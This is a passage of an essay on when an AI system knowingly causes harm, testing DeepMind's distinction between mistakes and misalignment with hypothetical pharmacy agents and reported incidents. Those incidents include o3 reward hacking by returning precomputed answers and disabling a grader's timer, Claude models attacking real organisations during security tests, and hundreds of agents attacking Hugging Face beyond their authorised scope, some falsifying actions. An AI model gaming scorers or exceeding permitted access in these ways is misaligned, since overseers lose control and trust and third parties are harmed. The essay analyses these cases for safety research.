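Legal and philosophical standards are partly attempts to make ordinary judgements more precise, so how ordinary people judge machines is relevant to them. In 2021, Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart gave 513 participants a story in which an agent knowingly risks causing serious harm. Depending on the version, the agent was a human, a company or an AI-controlled robot, and the harm either happened or didn't. Participants attributed similar mental states to all three agents, and their judgements of wrongness and blame were fairly similar.

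Kneer and Stuart let participants say that a robot "knew" something in a merely metaphorical sense, as when we say that a car "refuses" to start. Participants were generally unwilling to do so. But they blamed the robot less when the harm happened than when it didn't. Kneer and Stuart suggest that people may sense that blaming a machine for real damage could excuse the humans responsible.

The experiment is good evidence that people will credit an artificial agent with knowledge of a risk, but the agent in the story had clearly considered the risk before acting. The experiment did not test a robot that had stored the relevant fact and failed to retrieve it. To test that, researchers could tell one group that a pharmacy robot had never received information about the two drugs, a second that the information was in its memory but played no part in the approval, and a third that it retrieved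 the information and approved the order anyway. If the second group answered much like the third, that would suggest people count stored information as knowledge. Researchers could also ask each group both whether the robot *knew* of the danger and whether it *knowingly* put the patient at risk, to see whether people distinguish the two, as they seem to do with Ben and the closed bridge.

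## Requiring only stored knowledge

The broadest requirement would count an AI system as knowing about a danger if the fact is anywhere in its weights, even if nothing activates it. Only one of the four pharmacy agents, the one in Case 1, would then have made a mistake. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind's paper adopts this requirement. Its notion of knowing is expansive enough to suggest so, but even its fuller account leaves unclear whether a system knows a fact that played no part in what it did.

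### Intrinsic and extrinsic reasons

Shah and colleagues call an AI system's behaviour misaligned if its outputs cause harm for intrinsic reasons that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must lie in the system or its training process. A factor still counts if the system cannot put it into words but researchers could train a probe to predict it from the model's activations. In that sense, the system "knows" about the factor.

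Extrinsic reasons lie in the system's surroundings. In the paper's example, an AI makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and nobody has told the AI. Shah and colleagues classify this as a mistake.

They divide intrinsic reasons into incorrect inputs to training and flawed cognition with other causes, and admit the two may be hard to separate. Sycophancy could involve both. In a study they cite, a model's assessment of an argument agreed with the user's stated opinion 80% of the time. Human raters may have rewarded agreement during training, and part of the model may now infer the user's opinion and adjust the assessment to match.

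The short definitions depend on whether the system knew about the harm, but an intrinsic reason can be any factor behind the output. In another of the paper's examples, software disproportionately rejects loan applications from minority groups because part of the model changes its evaluation according to the applicant's protected status. Such software might be a simple formula that doesn't represent unfairness or harm. Shah and colleagues would still call it misaligned, although it knows nothing in the everyday sense.

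### Two readings of "know"

In the paper's discussion of "informed oversight", Shah and colleagues argue more broadly that developers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI knew when it produced an output and always judged correctly whether to endorse that output. They add that what the system knows includes "all information contained in the system", such as heuristics built in by training, which they compare to a person's unconscious biases.

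The text supports two readings. On the *factor reading*, a system knows the factors that produced its output. On the *contents reading*, it knows all the information it contains, including information that did not affect the output.

The definition of misalignment favours the factor reading because it concerns outputs that cause harm *for* intrinsic reasons, and a fact that made no difference to an output is not a reason for it. The comparison with unconscious bias also supports this reading, since the biases Shah and colleagues mention affect what a person does. But it is hard to read "all information contained in the system" as only the information that had an effect. Shah and colleagues also use intrinsic reasons to explain "know" in their definition of a mistake, so a broad sense of "know" means fewer harms count as mistakes.

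The two passages also conflict over prediction. In the definition, an intrinsic reason is something the system can in principle predict, but in the discussion of oversight, the system's knowledge is not limited to reasons it can explain or predict. Perhaps "predict" covers anything a probe could extract in the first passage and only what the model could report in the second, but Shah and colleagues don't say so.

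The readings disagree about Case 2. The agent knew of the danger on the contents reading, because the fact was in its weights, but not on the factor reading, because the fact did not influence the approval. They can also disagree about Case 3, where the agent represented the danger but the representation did not affect its decision. But if the agent ignored the danger because training had made it indifferent to patients, that indifference is a factor its designers would reject, and the harm is misalignment on either reading. The factor reading therefore avoids the main objection to requiring that an agent use what it knows, which was that the agent's indifference would excuse it.

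### DeepMind's own examples

Neither reading fits all of the paper's examples comfortably.

| Example | Paper's category | Factor reading | Contents reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke at a funeral | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |
| Overloaded power line | Mistake | Mistake | Depends on where the maintenance record was |
| Trader that forgets its fraud | Misalignment | Misalignment | Depends on whether any trace of the fraud remains |
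| Glue on pizza | Mistake | Disputed | Probably misalignment |

The funeral example shows that a stored general fact can't be enough. Any large language model has almost certainly stored the fact that jokes about death can hurt people in mourning. The AI lacked only the information that this user was at a funeral. The contents reading must therefore also require the system to contain information about the particular circumstances that make the output harmful. The agent in Case 2 meets this condition because both drug names were in its context window.

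The funeral example resembles Case 2 if the user mentions the funeral in the morning and asks for a joke that afternoon in the same conversation, and nothing about the funeral is active when the model writes the joke. On the contents reading, the joke is misalignment, though most people would call it a tactless lapse.

The power line example is a mistake on both readings if no one had recorded that the line needed maintenance. If a record was in a long log in the agent's context, the system contained it. If the record was in a database that the agent could have searched but didn't, whether the system contained it depends on whether the database is part of the system. On the factor reading, it doesn't matter where an unused record was.

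Shah and colleagues also discuss an AI that designs a new compound with unexpectedly destructive properties. They treat this as a mistake because the reason for the harm is in the environment. Yet a model that has stored enough chemistry might be able to work out the compound's properties given enough time, in which case it could "in principle" predict the danger. To still classify this example as a mistake, Shah and colleagues would have to limit how much reasoning "in principle" allows, much as Audi separates what people already believe from what they are only disposed to believe.

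In the trader example, training rewards an AI for making money on the stock market and penalises it for getting caught insider trading. This may select for a system that "honestly" believes its actions are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraud. If it has completely forgotten, the model may contain no record of what it did. Shah and colleagues can still call it misaligned because of two factors behind the trades: the reward favoured undetected fraud, and part of the model may track whether an action will be caught and adjust the model's behaviour accordingly. They can include a system that no longer has the knowledge because they extend "knowledge" to the training process.

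### Did the model know that glue is not food?

In May 2024, Google's AI search summaries suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Shah and colleagues cite this as a present-day mistake in which an AI fails to recognise sarcasm and presents it as serious advice. *AI Overviews*, Google's blog post about the feature, also attributes the advice to sarcastic or trolling content from discussion forums. The suggestion seems to have come from text the feature found on the web, not from the model's stored knowledge.

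The model had nevertheless almost certainly stored the fact that glue isn't food, because that fact is so common in ordinary writing. The bad advice doesn't show how the model would have answered if asked whether glue is edible. The model could not have stored the fact that this particular post was a joke, so it had to work that out from the text, and the stored fact that people don't eat glue would have been a good clue.

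The glue-on-pizza example is therefore very similar to Case 2. The weights probably contained the general fact, the context contained the particulars, and the model didn't connect them. On the contents reading, DeepMind's standard example of a mistake counts as misalignment. It is not an isolated example. Fortune (2024) quotes a complaint that the same feature told people bitten by a rattlesnake to do exactly what they should not do, and snakebite advice is also widely available.

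The factor reading doesn't settle the matter either, because we can describe the same behaviour in two ways. We could say that the system failed to recognise sarcasm, which is a missing ability and sounds like a mistake, or that it gave jokes on forums the same weight as serious advice, which is a factor inside the system that its designers would not endorse.

### Is a failure to retrieve an intrinsic reason?

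The same difficulty arises in the pharmacy. The stored fact was not a reason for the approval in Case 2, but the agent's failure to retrieve it might have been.

There is a good case for calling this failure intrinsic. The order contained both drug names and the weights contained the interaction, so nothing was missing from the agent's surroundings. Researchers might be able to predict the failure by training a probe on the agent's activations from 1,000 dangerous orders to identify which ones the agent would approve. If the probe worked on new orders, the failure would seem to meet the paper's definition, and no designer of a pharmacy agent would endorse it. Examining the model would also be enough to assess Case 2. Shah and colleagues say this is true of misalignment on a given input, whereas assessing mistakes requires looking at the wider deployment.

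But this argument also applies to Case 1. That agent's ignorance is a feature of its weights, and a probe might predict its errors by detecting that a drug is unfamiliar. One could even describe the gap in its training text as an incorrect input to training. Almost every error would then count as misalignment unless the AI lacked information about its situation. Shah and colleagues can't have meant this, because they attribute mistakes to a lack of capabilities or information and say that making AI systems more capable is a major way to reduce them. So the mere absence of an ability can't be an intrinsic reason in their sense.

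It is more useful to ask why the agent failed to retrieve the fact. If the order's unusual layout didn't trigger recall, the failure is a limit on the agent's abilities, and the harm is a mistake. But training may have rewarded the agent for clearing the queue and penalised it for holding orders, so that it learned not to look for interactions. The reward is then an intrinsic reason for the harm, as it was for the trader, and the harm is misalignment even though the agent never thought of the danger.

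Developers could distinguish these explanations by comparing copies of the agent. The following numbers are invented:

| Copy of the agent | Direct questions answered correctly | Dangerous orders held |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 96% | 70% |
| After reward training | 96% | 12% |
| After the same training without the penalty for holding orders | 96% | 68% |

All three copies have stored the fact, but the agent uses it much less after training that penalises holds. The third copy shows that the penalty caused this drop. If the agent had held only 12% of dangerous orders before the reward training too, there would be no reason to attribute the low rate to the reward. On the factor reading, the category in Case 2 depends on the agent's training history as well as its stored knowledge and the approval.

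### The argument for counting everything stored

DeepMind's account suggests an argument for requiring only stored knowledge, though Shah and colleagues don't set it out in this form. They group harms into areas of risk by countermeasure. The main countermeasure to misalignment is oversight that draws on the AI's own knowledge, which can in principle find whatever information the system contains. If the system contained information about a harm, oversight could have prevented it, so the harm belongs under misalignment. Requiring more than stored knowledge would also excuse systems that had learned in training not to notice harm.

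The premise about the categories' purpose is correct, but their countermeasures overlap. A separate interaction checker would have stopped the order in Case 2, and Shah and colleagues list such "shields" as a defence against mistakes. Knowing that oversight could have prevented a harm therefore doesn't tell us which category the harm belongs in.

Debate, one of the methods that Shah and colleagues favour, gives some support to the premise about what oversight can find. It sets two copies of an AI against each other, and each tries to show a human judge what is wrong with the other's answer. A second copy of the pharmacy agent, told to find the worst flaw in the approval, would be in much the same position as the agent answering the investigator's question, and would probably mention the interaction. Debate would fail in Case 1 because neither copy has stored the fact. The contents reading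 reflects this practical difference between the two agents, which a requirement of active knowledge would leave out.

Even if this is possible in principle, there are many practical obstacles. Shah and colleagues say they don't know whether informed oversight will work. They describe research showing that one method for finding a model's knowledge without labelled examples detected the most conspicuous features of the data instead of which statements were true. Overseers may also not know which of a model's many stored facts to look for.

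Even if overseers could always find the fact, that alone would not justify treating the agent as an adversary. Debate can help with a forgetful agent as well as a deceptive one. DeepMind's precautions against untrusted insiders are meant for systems that may work against their overseers. The agent in Case 2 conceals nothing, so these precautions offer little more than an ordinary checker would.

The worry about excusing systems is the strongest part of the argument, but it doesn't support counting everything stored. Suppose the reward for clearing the queue first made the pharmacy agent stop retrieving the interaction, and later erased it from the weights. Requiring stored knowledge would excuse the agent once the fact was gone, even though its training had only become worse. An investigator who examined the training would find the same fault at both stages. The loophole is a reason to examine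 the training process, as under the factor reading, since training can change more than what is stored.

### How few mistakes would remain

If stored knowledge is enough, a model that has learned from much of the public record can make very few mistakes about known dangers. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how much models store and how much of it they can recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and graded more than four million answers.

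To test storage, they gave a model the part of the article that led up to the fact and asked it either to complete the statement or to answer a question about it. To test recall, they asked four questions without that passage, varying the wording and the direction. For example, a model might know where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail to name Oasis when asked which band first played at the Boardwalk club. If $g(q)$ is the proportion of correct answers to question $q$ among those the grader marked correct or incorrect, their definitions are

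$$\text{encoded: } \exists q \in E_f,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall q \in Q_f,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

where $E_f$ contains the two storage tasks for a fact $f$, and $Q_f$ contains the four recall questions. Success on either storage task shows that the model has encoded the fact, but it knows the fact only if it succeeds on all four questions.

The best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without intermediate reasoning. Obscure facts were almost as likely as popular ones to be in these models' weights, but were much harder to recall.

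Suppose a model has encoded 96 out of 100 facts and fails to recall 30 of the 100. At most four of those 30 are missing from the weights, so at least 26 of the failures (about 87%) involve stored facts. If each failure led to harm and the particular circumstances were in the context, at least 26 of the 30 failures would count as misalignment under the contents reading.

These findings are only a rough guide to harmful acts. Models may have stored fewer warnings about rare drug combinations than facts from Wikipedia, which is a prominent source of training text. On the other hand, Calderon and colleagues asked directly about each fact, whereas an agent checking orders has to recall an interaction that nobody has mentioned, so it may fail more often than the models in the study did.

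The contents reading also has an odd consequence for upgrades. Suppose the pharmacy, hoping to reduce mistakes, replaces the agent in Case 1 with a more capable model whose training covered the interaction but which never retrieves that knowledge when handling orders. The new agent approves the same prescriptions and the same patients are injured, but under this reading their injuries now result from misalignment rather than a mistake.

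An example from Shah and colleagues' own paper illustrates the problem. They say that if scientists had not already given a warning, an AI might have developed "mirror life", organisms made from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, without understanding the risks. A model trained after the warning has probably stored it. If the model designed such an organism without retrieving the warning, this would no longer count as a mistake under the contents reading.

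### Can the contents reading be repaired?

Defenders of the contents reading could accept that few harmful acts would count as mistakes. Calderon and colleagues argue that models missing facts need more data or greater size, while models that fail to recall facts they have need changes to later training. Better training is also DeepMind's first line of defence against misalignment, so recall failures might reasonably be classed as misalignment. But that category would contain both systems that fail to recall what they know and systems that deceive, and developers would have to separate them before deciding which to treat as untrusted insiders.

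Another response is to require more than bare storage, since a model can store a fact to different degrees. The study's definition of "known" would exclude facts that a model can produce only when given the passage leading up to them. But an agent like the one in Case 2 could answer all the direct questions correctly and still overlook the interaction in an order, so even a stricter test of recall under questioning would count it as knowing about the interaction.

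A third response relies on the condition that designers would not endorse the reason for the harm. Calderon and colleagues found that intermediate reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. The pharmacy agent writes no chain of thought. If its developer turned this reasoning off to save money, knowing that the agent would miss more drug interactions, the developer arguably accepted the reason for the lapse. That would shift attention to the developer, who deserves some of it. But accepting a risk is not quite endorsing it, and the same lapse would be misalignment if the developer had not considered the trade-off.

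None of these responses gives a good reason to put every lapse in the same category as deception. The contents reading works better as advice to overseers than as a test of whether the system was misaligned. Overseers should search everything a system contains for information that might reveal a harm.

### Asking a model afterwards

The easiest way to find out what a model knew is to ask it. METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, did this with OpenAI's o3 after it had engaged in reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. In one example in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, and disabled a function the scorer needed to measure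 the running time.

METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably answered that its reward hacking was in line with what users wanted.

Ten consistent answers are good evidence that o3 had the knowledge it needed to recognise the plan as a hack, but they don't show that it was using this knowledge when it wrote the plan. The question mentions the user's intention and shows o3 the finished plan, which prompts a comparison o3 may not have made earlier. METR could test this by showing the plan to a new copy of o3 that had not written it. If the copy also said "no" ten times out of ten, its answers could not come from anything it had thought while writing the plan.

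The programs themselves are better evidence of which knowledge was active. In a code comment, o3 wrote that the function returns the precomputed answer and that the grader's timing calls are skipped. OpenAI also shared 25 of o3's private chains of thought with METR, which found that the reasoning in them closely matched what the model had described in its output. The model was evidently using information about how its hacks worked, but it could have done so without considering that the user would object.

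On another task, METR added different instructions to the prompt and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference, and it still planned to hack in most runs. When the prompt said that the work would help scientists and have real-world consequences, o3 planned to hack in 14 of 20 runs. If o3 had only failed to recall that users dislike cheating, a reminder should have helped, just as mentioning interactions would help a forgetful pharmacist. The results suggest that on this task o3 was closer to the indifferent agent than to the agent in Case 2. METR cautions that the scenario with real stakes was contrived in ways that o3 could probably recognise, so it may have behaved as if nothing was at stake.

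A transcript may not show whether a model that broke a rule had forgotten it. METR excluded one task from its analysis because models often used software operations that the instructions prohibited, and METR could not tell whether they had forgotten the rule or had learned to break it for a higher score.

The two readings also give different verdicts on the tasks where o3 said its hacks were acceptable, but the verdicts are the reverse of those in Case 2. If those answers were honest, o3 may have contained no information that the user would object, and on the contents reading any resulting harm would then be a mistake. METR thinks models learn to cheat because training rewards it. On the factor reading, that reward is an intrinsic reason for the hack, whatever the model says afterwards, so the harm would be misalignment.

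For some purposes, nobody needs to know what the model understood. NIST, the US standards agency, counts a solution as cheating on an evaluation if it violates the evaluator's intent, and does not try to establish whether the model understood this or should have. A score obtained by exploiting the test is invalid either way. A developer deciding how to prevent the next hack does need to know what the model understood, because clearer instructions may be enough for a model that misunderstood the task, but they had little effect on o3.

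### DeepMind's wording since April 2025

Google DeepMind does not appear to have revised its definition since the paper came out, although it has described misalignment in other ways. In the accompanying blog post, Dragan and colleagues mention awareness only in connection with deceptive alignment, in which a system becomes aware that its goals conflict with human instructions and deliberately tries to bypass safety measures. In a September 2025 update to its framework for severe risks, Google DeepMind (2025) attributed misalignment risks to a model's "potential for undirected action", which concerns what a model might do without instructions, regardless of what it knows.

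The laboratory's safety team still endorses the original paper. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, call it the best place to read about the team's overall vision, and they offer no new account of knowledge. They also describe "model forensics", which investigates whether malign intent caused a model's suspicious behaviour. In one investigation, a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself turned out to be responding to ambiguous instructions. The investigators could not have identified the factors that produced this behaviour from a list of everything the model had stored about self-preservation.

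## Requiring knowledge that was active or within reach

A list of what a model has stored can't show what the model was doing with that information when it acted. This is the main attraction of an occurrent requirement, on which an AI system knowingly causes harm only if its knowledge of the harm is active while it acts. The argument for it has three premises:

1. "Knowingly" relates an act to the agent's state at the time of the act.
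2. An agent can disregard a fact only if the fact is active.
3. In Case 2, the danger was not active during the approval.

If all three are true, the agent in Case 2 did not disregard the patient's safety or knowingly injure her, and the harm is a mistake in DeepMind's sense.

Ordinary speech supports the first premise, since we would say that Ben knew the bridge was closed but not that he knowingly drove towards a closed bridge. The second is Zimmerman's point that nobody can heed or ignore a belief that isn't occurrent. The example stipulates the third, which would be the hardest to establish for a real agent.

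### Habits

People perform habitual acts without thinking about what they know, so habits look like counterexamples. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) gives the example of tying shoes. Many people can't immediately say whether their method involves looping the lace around the right thumb. They must have this information, because they tie their shoes successfully, but to retrieve it they have to tie a shoe or imagine tying one. Similarly, a cyclist turning right typically starts by steering left, yet most cyclists describe the opposite when they explain how to turn.

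The cyclist, though, is using the information at the time, as is Greenberg's driver when changing gear. These examples therefore refute a requirement of occurrent knowledge only if "active" means conscious or reportable.

A habit that no longer depends on the relevant fact is more of a problem. Suppose a man parks across his neighbour's wheelchair ramp every evening. The first time, he realised she wouldn't be able to get out, and parked there anyway. Years later he does it without thinking of her, and nothing about the way he parks depends on the ramp. It still seems right to say he knowingly blocks it.

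A defender of the occurrent requirement can trace tonight's parking back to the first evening, when the man did have his neighbour in mind. That is plausible for him, but a model's habit may not have begun with any such thought. If the pharmacy agent learned to approve orders quickly because training rewarded speed on thousands of harmless ones, it may never have represented a danger while the habit was forming. In that case, tracing the habit back leads to the developer's choice of reward, not to a moment when the agent disregarded a patient.

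### Acts with many steps

An agent may work for hours or days, which makes "the time of the act" ambiguous. Suppose a pharmacy agent is preparing 500 prescription renewals. At step 20 it notices that some patients take two drugs that are dangerous together, decides to go ahead, and writes a program to send the orders. When the program runs at step 300, the agent is processing only file names and error messages. Its knowledge of the danger is inactive by then, but that does not make the harm a mistake. Similarly, someone who sets a trap and is asleep when it injures a person has still injured that person knowingly.

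The first premise needs to refer to the period in which the agent settles on the harmful course or keeps to it, because knowledge of the danger may have been active only earlier. Suppose that at step 20 the agent had instead written itself a reminder to hold the dangerous orders, and the software had dropped the reminder from the context before step 300. The agent would have sent the orders because it had lost the information. An investigator therefore has to find out how the agent reached its decision, since a search for any mention of the danger would give the same result for both agents.

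### Training that discourages thinking about harm

If a charge of misalignment requires occurrent knowledge of harm, a developer could seemingly avoid every such charge by training a system not to think about harm. Whether this works depends on what the system learns.

Suppose that before a new round of training, the pharmacy agent considers interactions on 70% of orders for two drugs, whether or not the pair is dangerous. Afterwards, one version has learned to skip the check generally and considers interactions on only 5% of all such orders. Another version still considers them on 60% of the harmless orders but on only 5% of the dangerous ones. It could not skip the check selectively unless something in it distinguished dangerous orders from harmless ones. That could be information about the danger itself, which would then be active and affect what the agent did, or a cruder cue, such as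 the names of drugs that often led to holds during training.

The occurrent requirement can therefore cover an agent that looks away from danger, if investigators examine the activations early enough, but not an agent that never looks. Shah and colleagues would excuse neither, because their broad notion of knowing includes a learned "instinctive" bias, and even training that makes a model "honestly believe" a harmful action is good. An occurrent requirement would thus change DeepMind's scheme rather than clarify it. The change is defensible for the agent that never looks, since its training is at fault but nothing in its processing works against the patient.

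### A fact can be available for one task and not another

The occurrent requirement also treats two very different versions of Case 2 alike. In one version, the agent nearly always recalls the interaction but missed it on this order, while in the other, the agent never recalls it unless someone asks. Requiring the fact to be accessible for the particular choice would distinguish the two.

Elga and Rayo explain accessibility by asking whether any English word ends in "mt". Most people have to think about it, although they have known how to spell "dreamt" for years. If someone had told them beforehand that "dreamt" ends in "mt", they might have said they already knew that. On Elga and Rayo's account, the information was in memory all along but was not accessible, meaning immediately available, for answering this question until they solved the puzzle. Elga and Rayo doubt that the solver also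 learns something new, though they acknowledge that others disagree.

They compare this to the reverse phone books that hackers prized in the early 1980s. A reverse phone book lists the same names and numbers as an ordinary one but sorts them by number. A hacker who had a number could find the name at once instead of reading through hundreds of pages of an ordinary phone book.

The investigator's question to the pharmacy agent is like the announcement about "dreamt". The order is more like the original puzzle, because the interaction is relevant to the agent's task but the agent has to find it on its own.

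Elga and Rayo record such differences in an "access table", which pairs each kind of choice situation with the information available in it. For the agent in Case 2, the table might begin like this:

| Choice situation | Information accessible |
|---|---|
| Someone asks whether the two drugs are safe together | They are dangerous together |
| An order for both drugs arrives | Nothing relevant |

They argue that any account of an agent with imperfect recall needs something like these rows. Their example is Jack, who immediately answers "apartment 23-H" when asked where Beatrice Ogden lives, but cannot answer when asked who lives in 23-H. If we say simply that Jack believes Beatrice lives there, we predict that he can answer both questions, and if we deny it, we predict that he can answer neither.

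Elga and Rayo think it is appropriate to ascribe a belief to an agent when its whole access table predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with that belief. Appearing in one row is not enough by itself. A judgement about one harmful act can be based on just the row for the choice the agent faced. Levy similarly requires that information be "personally available", but access tables make explicit that availability depends on the task.

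The tables also don't specify how the agent comes up with the information. Elga and Rayo borrow an analogy from Rohit Parikh, in which a customer who wants a book quickly doesn't care whether the seller takes it from a warehouse or prints it on demand. An agent that could quickly work out the interaction from two facts about the enzyme would therefore have access to that information in their sense, even if it had never stored it.

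### Measuring accessibility

One way to test whether a fact was accessible is to see how often it becomes active in situations very like the actual one. Let $N(c)$ be a set of $n$ close variants of the actual situation $c$. For each variant $v$, let $a(v)$ be 1 if the fact becomes active before the agent commits itself and 0 if it doesn't. The fact was accessible in $c$ if

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{v \in N(c)} a(v) > \frac{1}{2}$$

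A fact that was active in the actual situation also counts as accessible, whatever happens in the variants.

This differs from the earlier measure of dispositional knowledge, which counted how often a model affirms a fact across a range of work. Here, an agent that recalls the danger but approves the order anyway still has access to its knowledge of the danger.

Each variant of Case 2 must contain the same system prompt and both drugs. The investigator can change the patient's details, the sequence of the drugs, the layout, and the number of other pending orders the software shows. Adding an instruction to check for interactions would not produce a close variant, because the instruction would help the agent remember the interaction.

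Suppose the investigator tests two agents on 200 variants. Both fit the description of Case 2, and both made their error when the queue was long. The numbers are invented.

| Queue | Variants | Danger active in the usually reliable agent | Danger active in the agent with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 160 | 148 (92.5%) | 15 (9.4%) |
| Long | 40 | 8 (20%) | 3 (7.5%) |
| All | 200 | 156 (78%) | 18 (9%) |

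In every variant, the usually reliable agent could have recognized the danger and the agent with a blind spot could not, although the same approval harmed the same patient.

### Who decides which variants are close?

One objection is that a judge can define "close" and "most" to get the desired verdict. The usually reliable agent shows the problem. It had access to its knowledge of the danger in 78% of all variants, but in only 20% of those with a long queue, as on the day of the error. Raising the threshold for "most" from half to 90% would also reverse the verdict based on all variants.

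The objection is weaker for the agent with a blind spot, which stays below 10% in every row. The verdict on that agent would be the same under any sensible choice of variants, so it doesn't depend much on who chose them.

Elga and Rayo face a similar difficulty in deciding how finely to divide the rows of an access table. They want the rows to be fine enough to account for as much of the agent's behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe it systematically, because a table with a separate row for every event explains nothing. By this standard, the long queue should have its own row, since it makes a large and regular difference. It would follow that the usually reliable agent could not access its knowledge of the danger on the day of the error, and that the error was a predictable effect of the long queue rather than an isolated slip.

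As with the range for dispositional knowledge, a row that contained only the failed order would be too narrow, so the investigator should check whether a proposed row predicts anything new. If long queues also make the agent miss other dangerous pairs on new orders, the row is justified. Fixing the variants and the threshold before the test, and publishing the results for each group, would further limit the judge's discretion.

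Some discretion will remain. Elga and Rayo leave open whether an agent has one correct access table or whether tables are models that we should judge by their usefulness. If they are models, people with different purposes may reasonably divide the same agent's situations differently.

### What Anthropic's models took to be real

Real incidents are less clear-cut than the four cases, partly because the agents had to work out what situation they were in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations while taking security tests. The company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which this had happened. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the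 firm that ran the tests. Such tests often include realistic details, so a target's realistic appearance was not clear evidence that it was real.

The models had no doubt stored the general fact that attacking strangers' computers does harm. But they needed knowledge that these particular computers belonged to strangers, and no amount of training could have provided it.

Opus 4.7 attacked the same organisation in four runs. Its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the target as real in each run, but it never stopped for that reason. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. This belief matters under DeepMind's definition of misalignment, which concerns harm against the developer's intent, because a model can know that a target is real and still believe that it has permission to attack. Anthropic is less clear about the other two runs. It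 does not attribute this reasoning to them specifically, but later says that the models that recognised a real system continued because they assumed it was part of the challenge.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet and wrote that, if so, its planned step would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, and did not revisit this conclusion. Its action reached 15 real systems. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realized, from the lengths the model had to go to, that this was no longer just a test.

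Mythos 5 considered whether it was carrying out a real attack and concluded that it wasn't. If knowledge requires belief, then it did not know the attack was real. To test whether the truth was within reach, Anthropic could rerun the model many times from just before it decided and count how often it reaches the right conclusion. The July post reports no such test. The Model Penal Code describes recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial risk, which may fit this run better than any of the requirements for knowledge, because the model considered the risk and dismissed it on weak evidence.

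An internal research model also treated its targets as part of the exercise for most of its run. It stopped when it concluded that one of them was real, which suggests that its mistaken belief had been influencing its behaviour.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6 in January. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the possibility that the target belonged to an unrelated third party appeared in only 1% of the model's blocks of reasoning, all around one point in the run. When Anthropic questioned the model later, 79% of its answers described the target as built for the exercise, and 21% as a real machine that belonged to the test. The model never suggested that the organisation was probably unconnected to the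 test.

This is the reverse of Case 2, where a question brings out the fact the agent missed. The later answers are consistent with a sincere false belief during the attack, but they could also be a new justification. The 1% figure counts only what the model wrote, and the model's activations may have represented the possibility more often. The most important detail is how the model dismissed the possibility on the occasion when it considered it.

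In July, Anthropic judged that the three incidents it had found were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description fits the research model well, but it doesn't fit Opus 4.7. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, and has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

### What the Hugging Face attackers took to be permitted

OpenAI's agents had much less reason to think they were allowed to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,200 agents taking a security test in July. OpenAI meant to keep them apart, but they found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. Most seem to have hoped that Hugging Face's systems would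 reveal how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it.

The agents' instructions allowed them to attack one target in one specified way, and their reasoning shows that they often understood this. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task.

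Agents that wrote this down and went ahead knew it, whether knowledge must be stored, accessible or active to count. It is less clear whether they used the knowledge. Recognizing the harm seems to have changed what two agents did. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and another went on with the attack but avoided shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines on ethical grounds. Recognizing the harm may have changed nothing for an agent that noted the problem and carried on exactly as before, but that agent still knew, as the indifferent pharmacy agent did.

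Some agents were also confused about who could give permission. One took the lack of objections on the message board to mean it could continue. METR suggests that agents may have treated requests from other agents as instructions, and one researcher noted that training had taught them to cooperate in certain cases. Permission from other agents would not change the verdict under DeepMind's definition, which refers to what the developer intended.

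METR's finding that agents "often" recognised the attack as unintended comes from scans of 10 to 30 transcripts, so it doesn't establish what each of the 700 agents had in mind. The requirement that knowledge be accessible is useful here because about 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, worked on similar tasks and read many of the same messages. If most of the copies that joined the attack wrote that it was out of scope, that would be good evidence that the fact was accessible to a copy that didn't write it. METR does not report that proportion, and the comparison would be imperfect because the agents influenced one another.

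METR's records have other limits. The investigators relied on AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR warns that their summaries may be too charitable. At least 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents under investigation had falsified, though METR noticed only small tests of this kind. The agents under investigation apparently had little interest in altering their written reasoning, which is the best available evidence of what they knew.

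Investigators also couldn't rerun the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the attack. They therefore couldn't vary the situation to measure how accessible the knowledge was, or change a representation to see whether the model was using it.

### Choosing a requirement for a purpose

Applied to the four pharmacy cases, the requirements give these verdicts:

| | Stored | Accessible | Active | Used |
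|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |
| Case 2 | Misalignment | Depends on the agent and the variants | Mistake | Mistake |
| Case 3 | Misalignment | Misalignment | Misalignment | Mistake |
| Case 4 | Misalignment | Misalignment | Misalignment | Misalignment |

**Choosing a repair.** An engineer needs more than one column, because a missing fact and an unreachable one call for different repairs.

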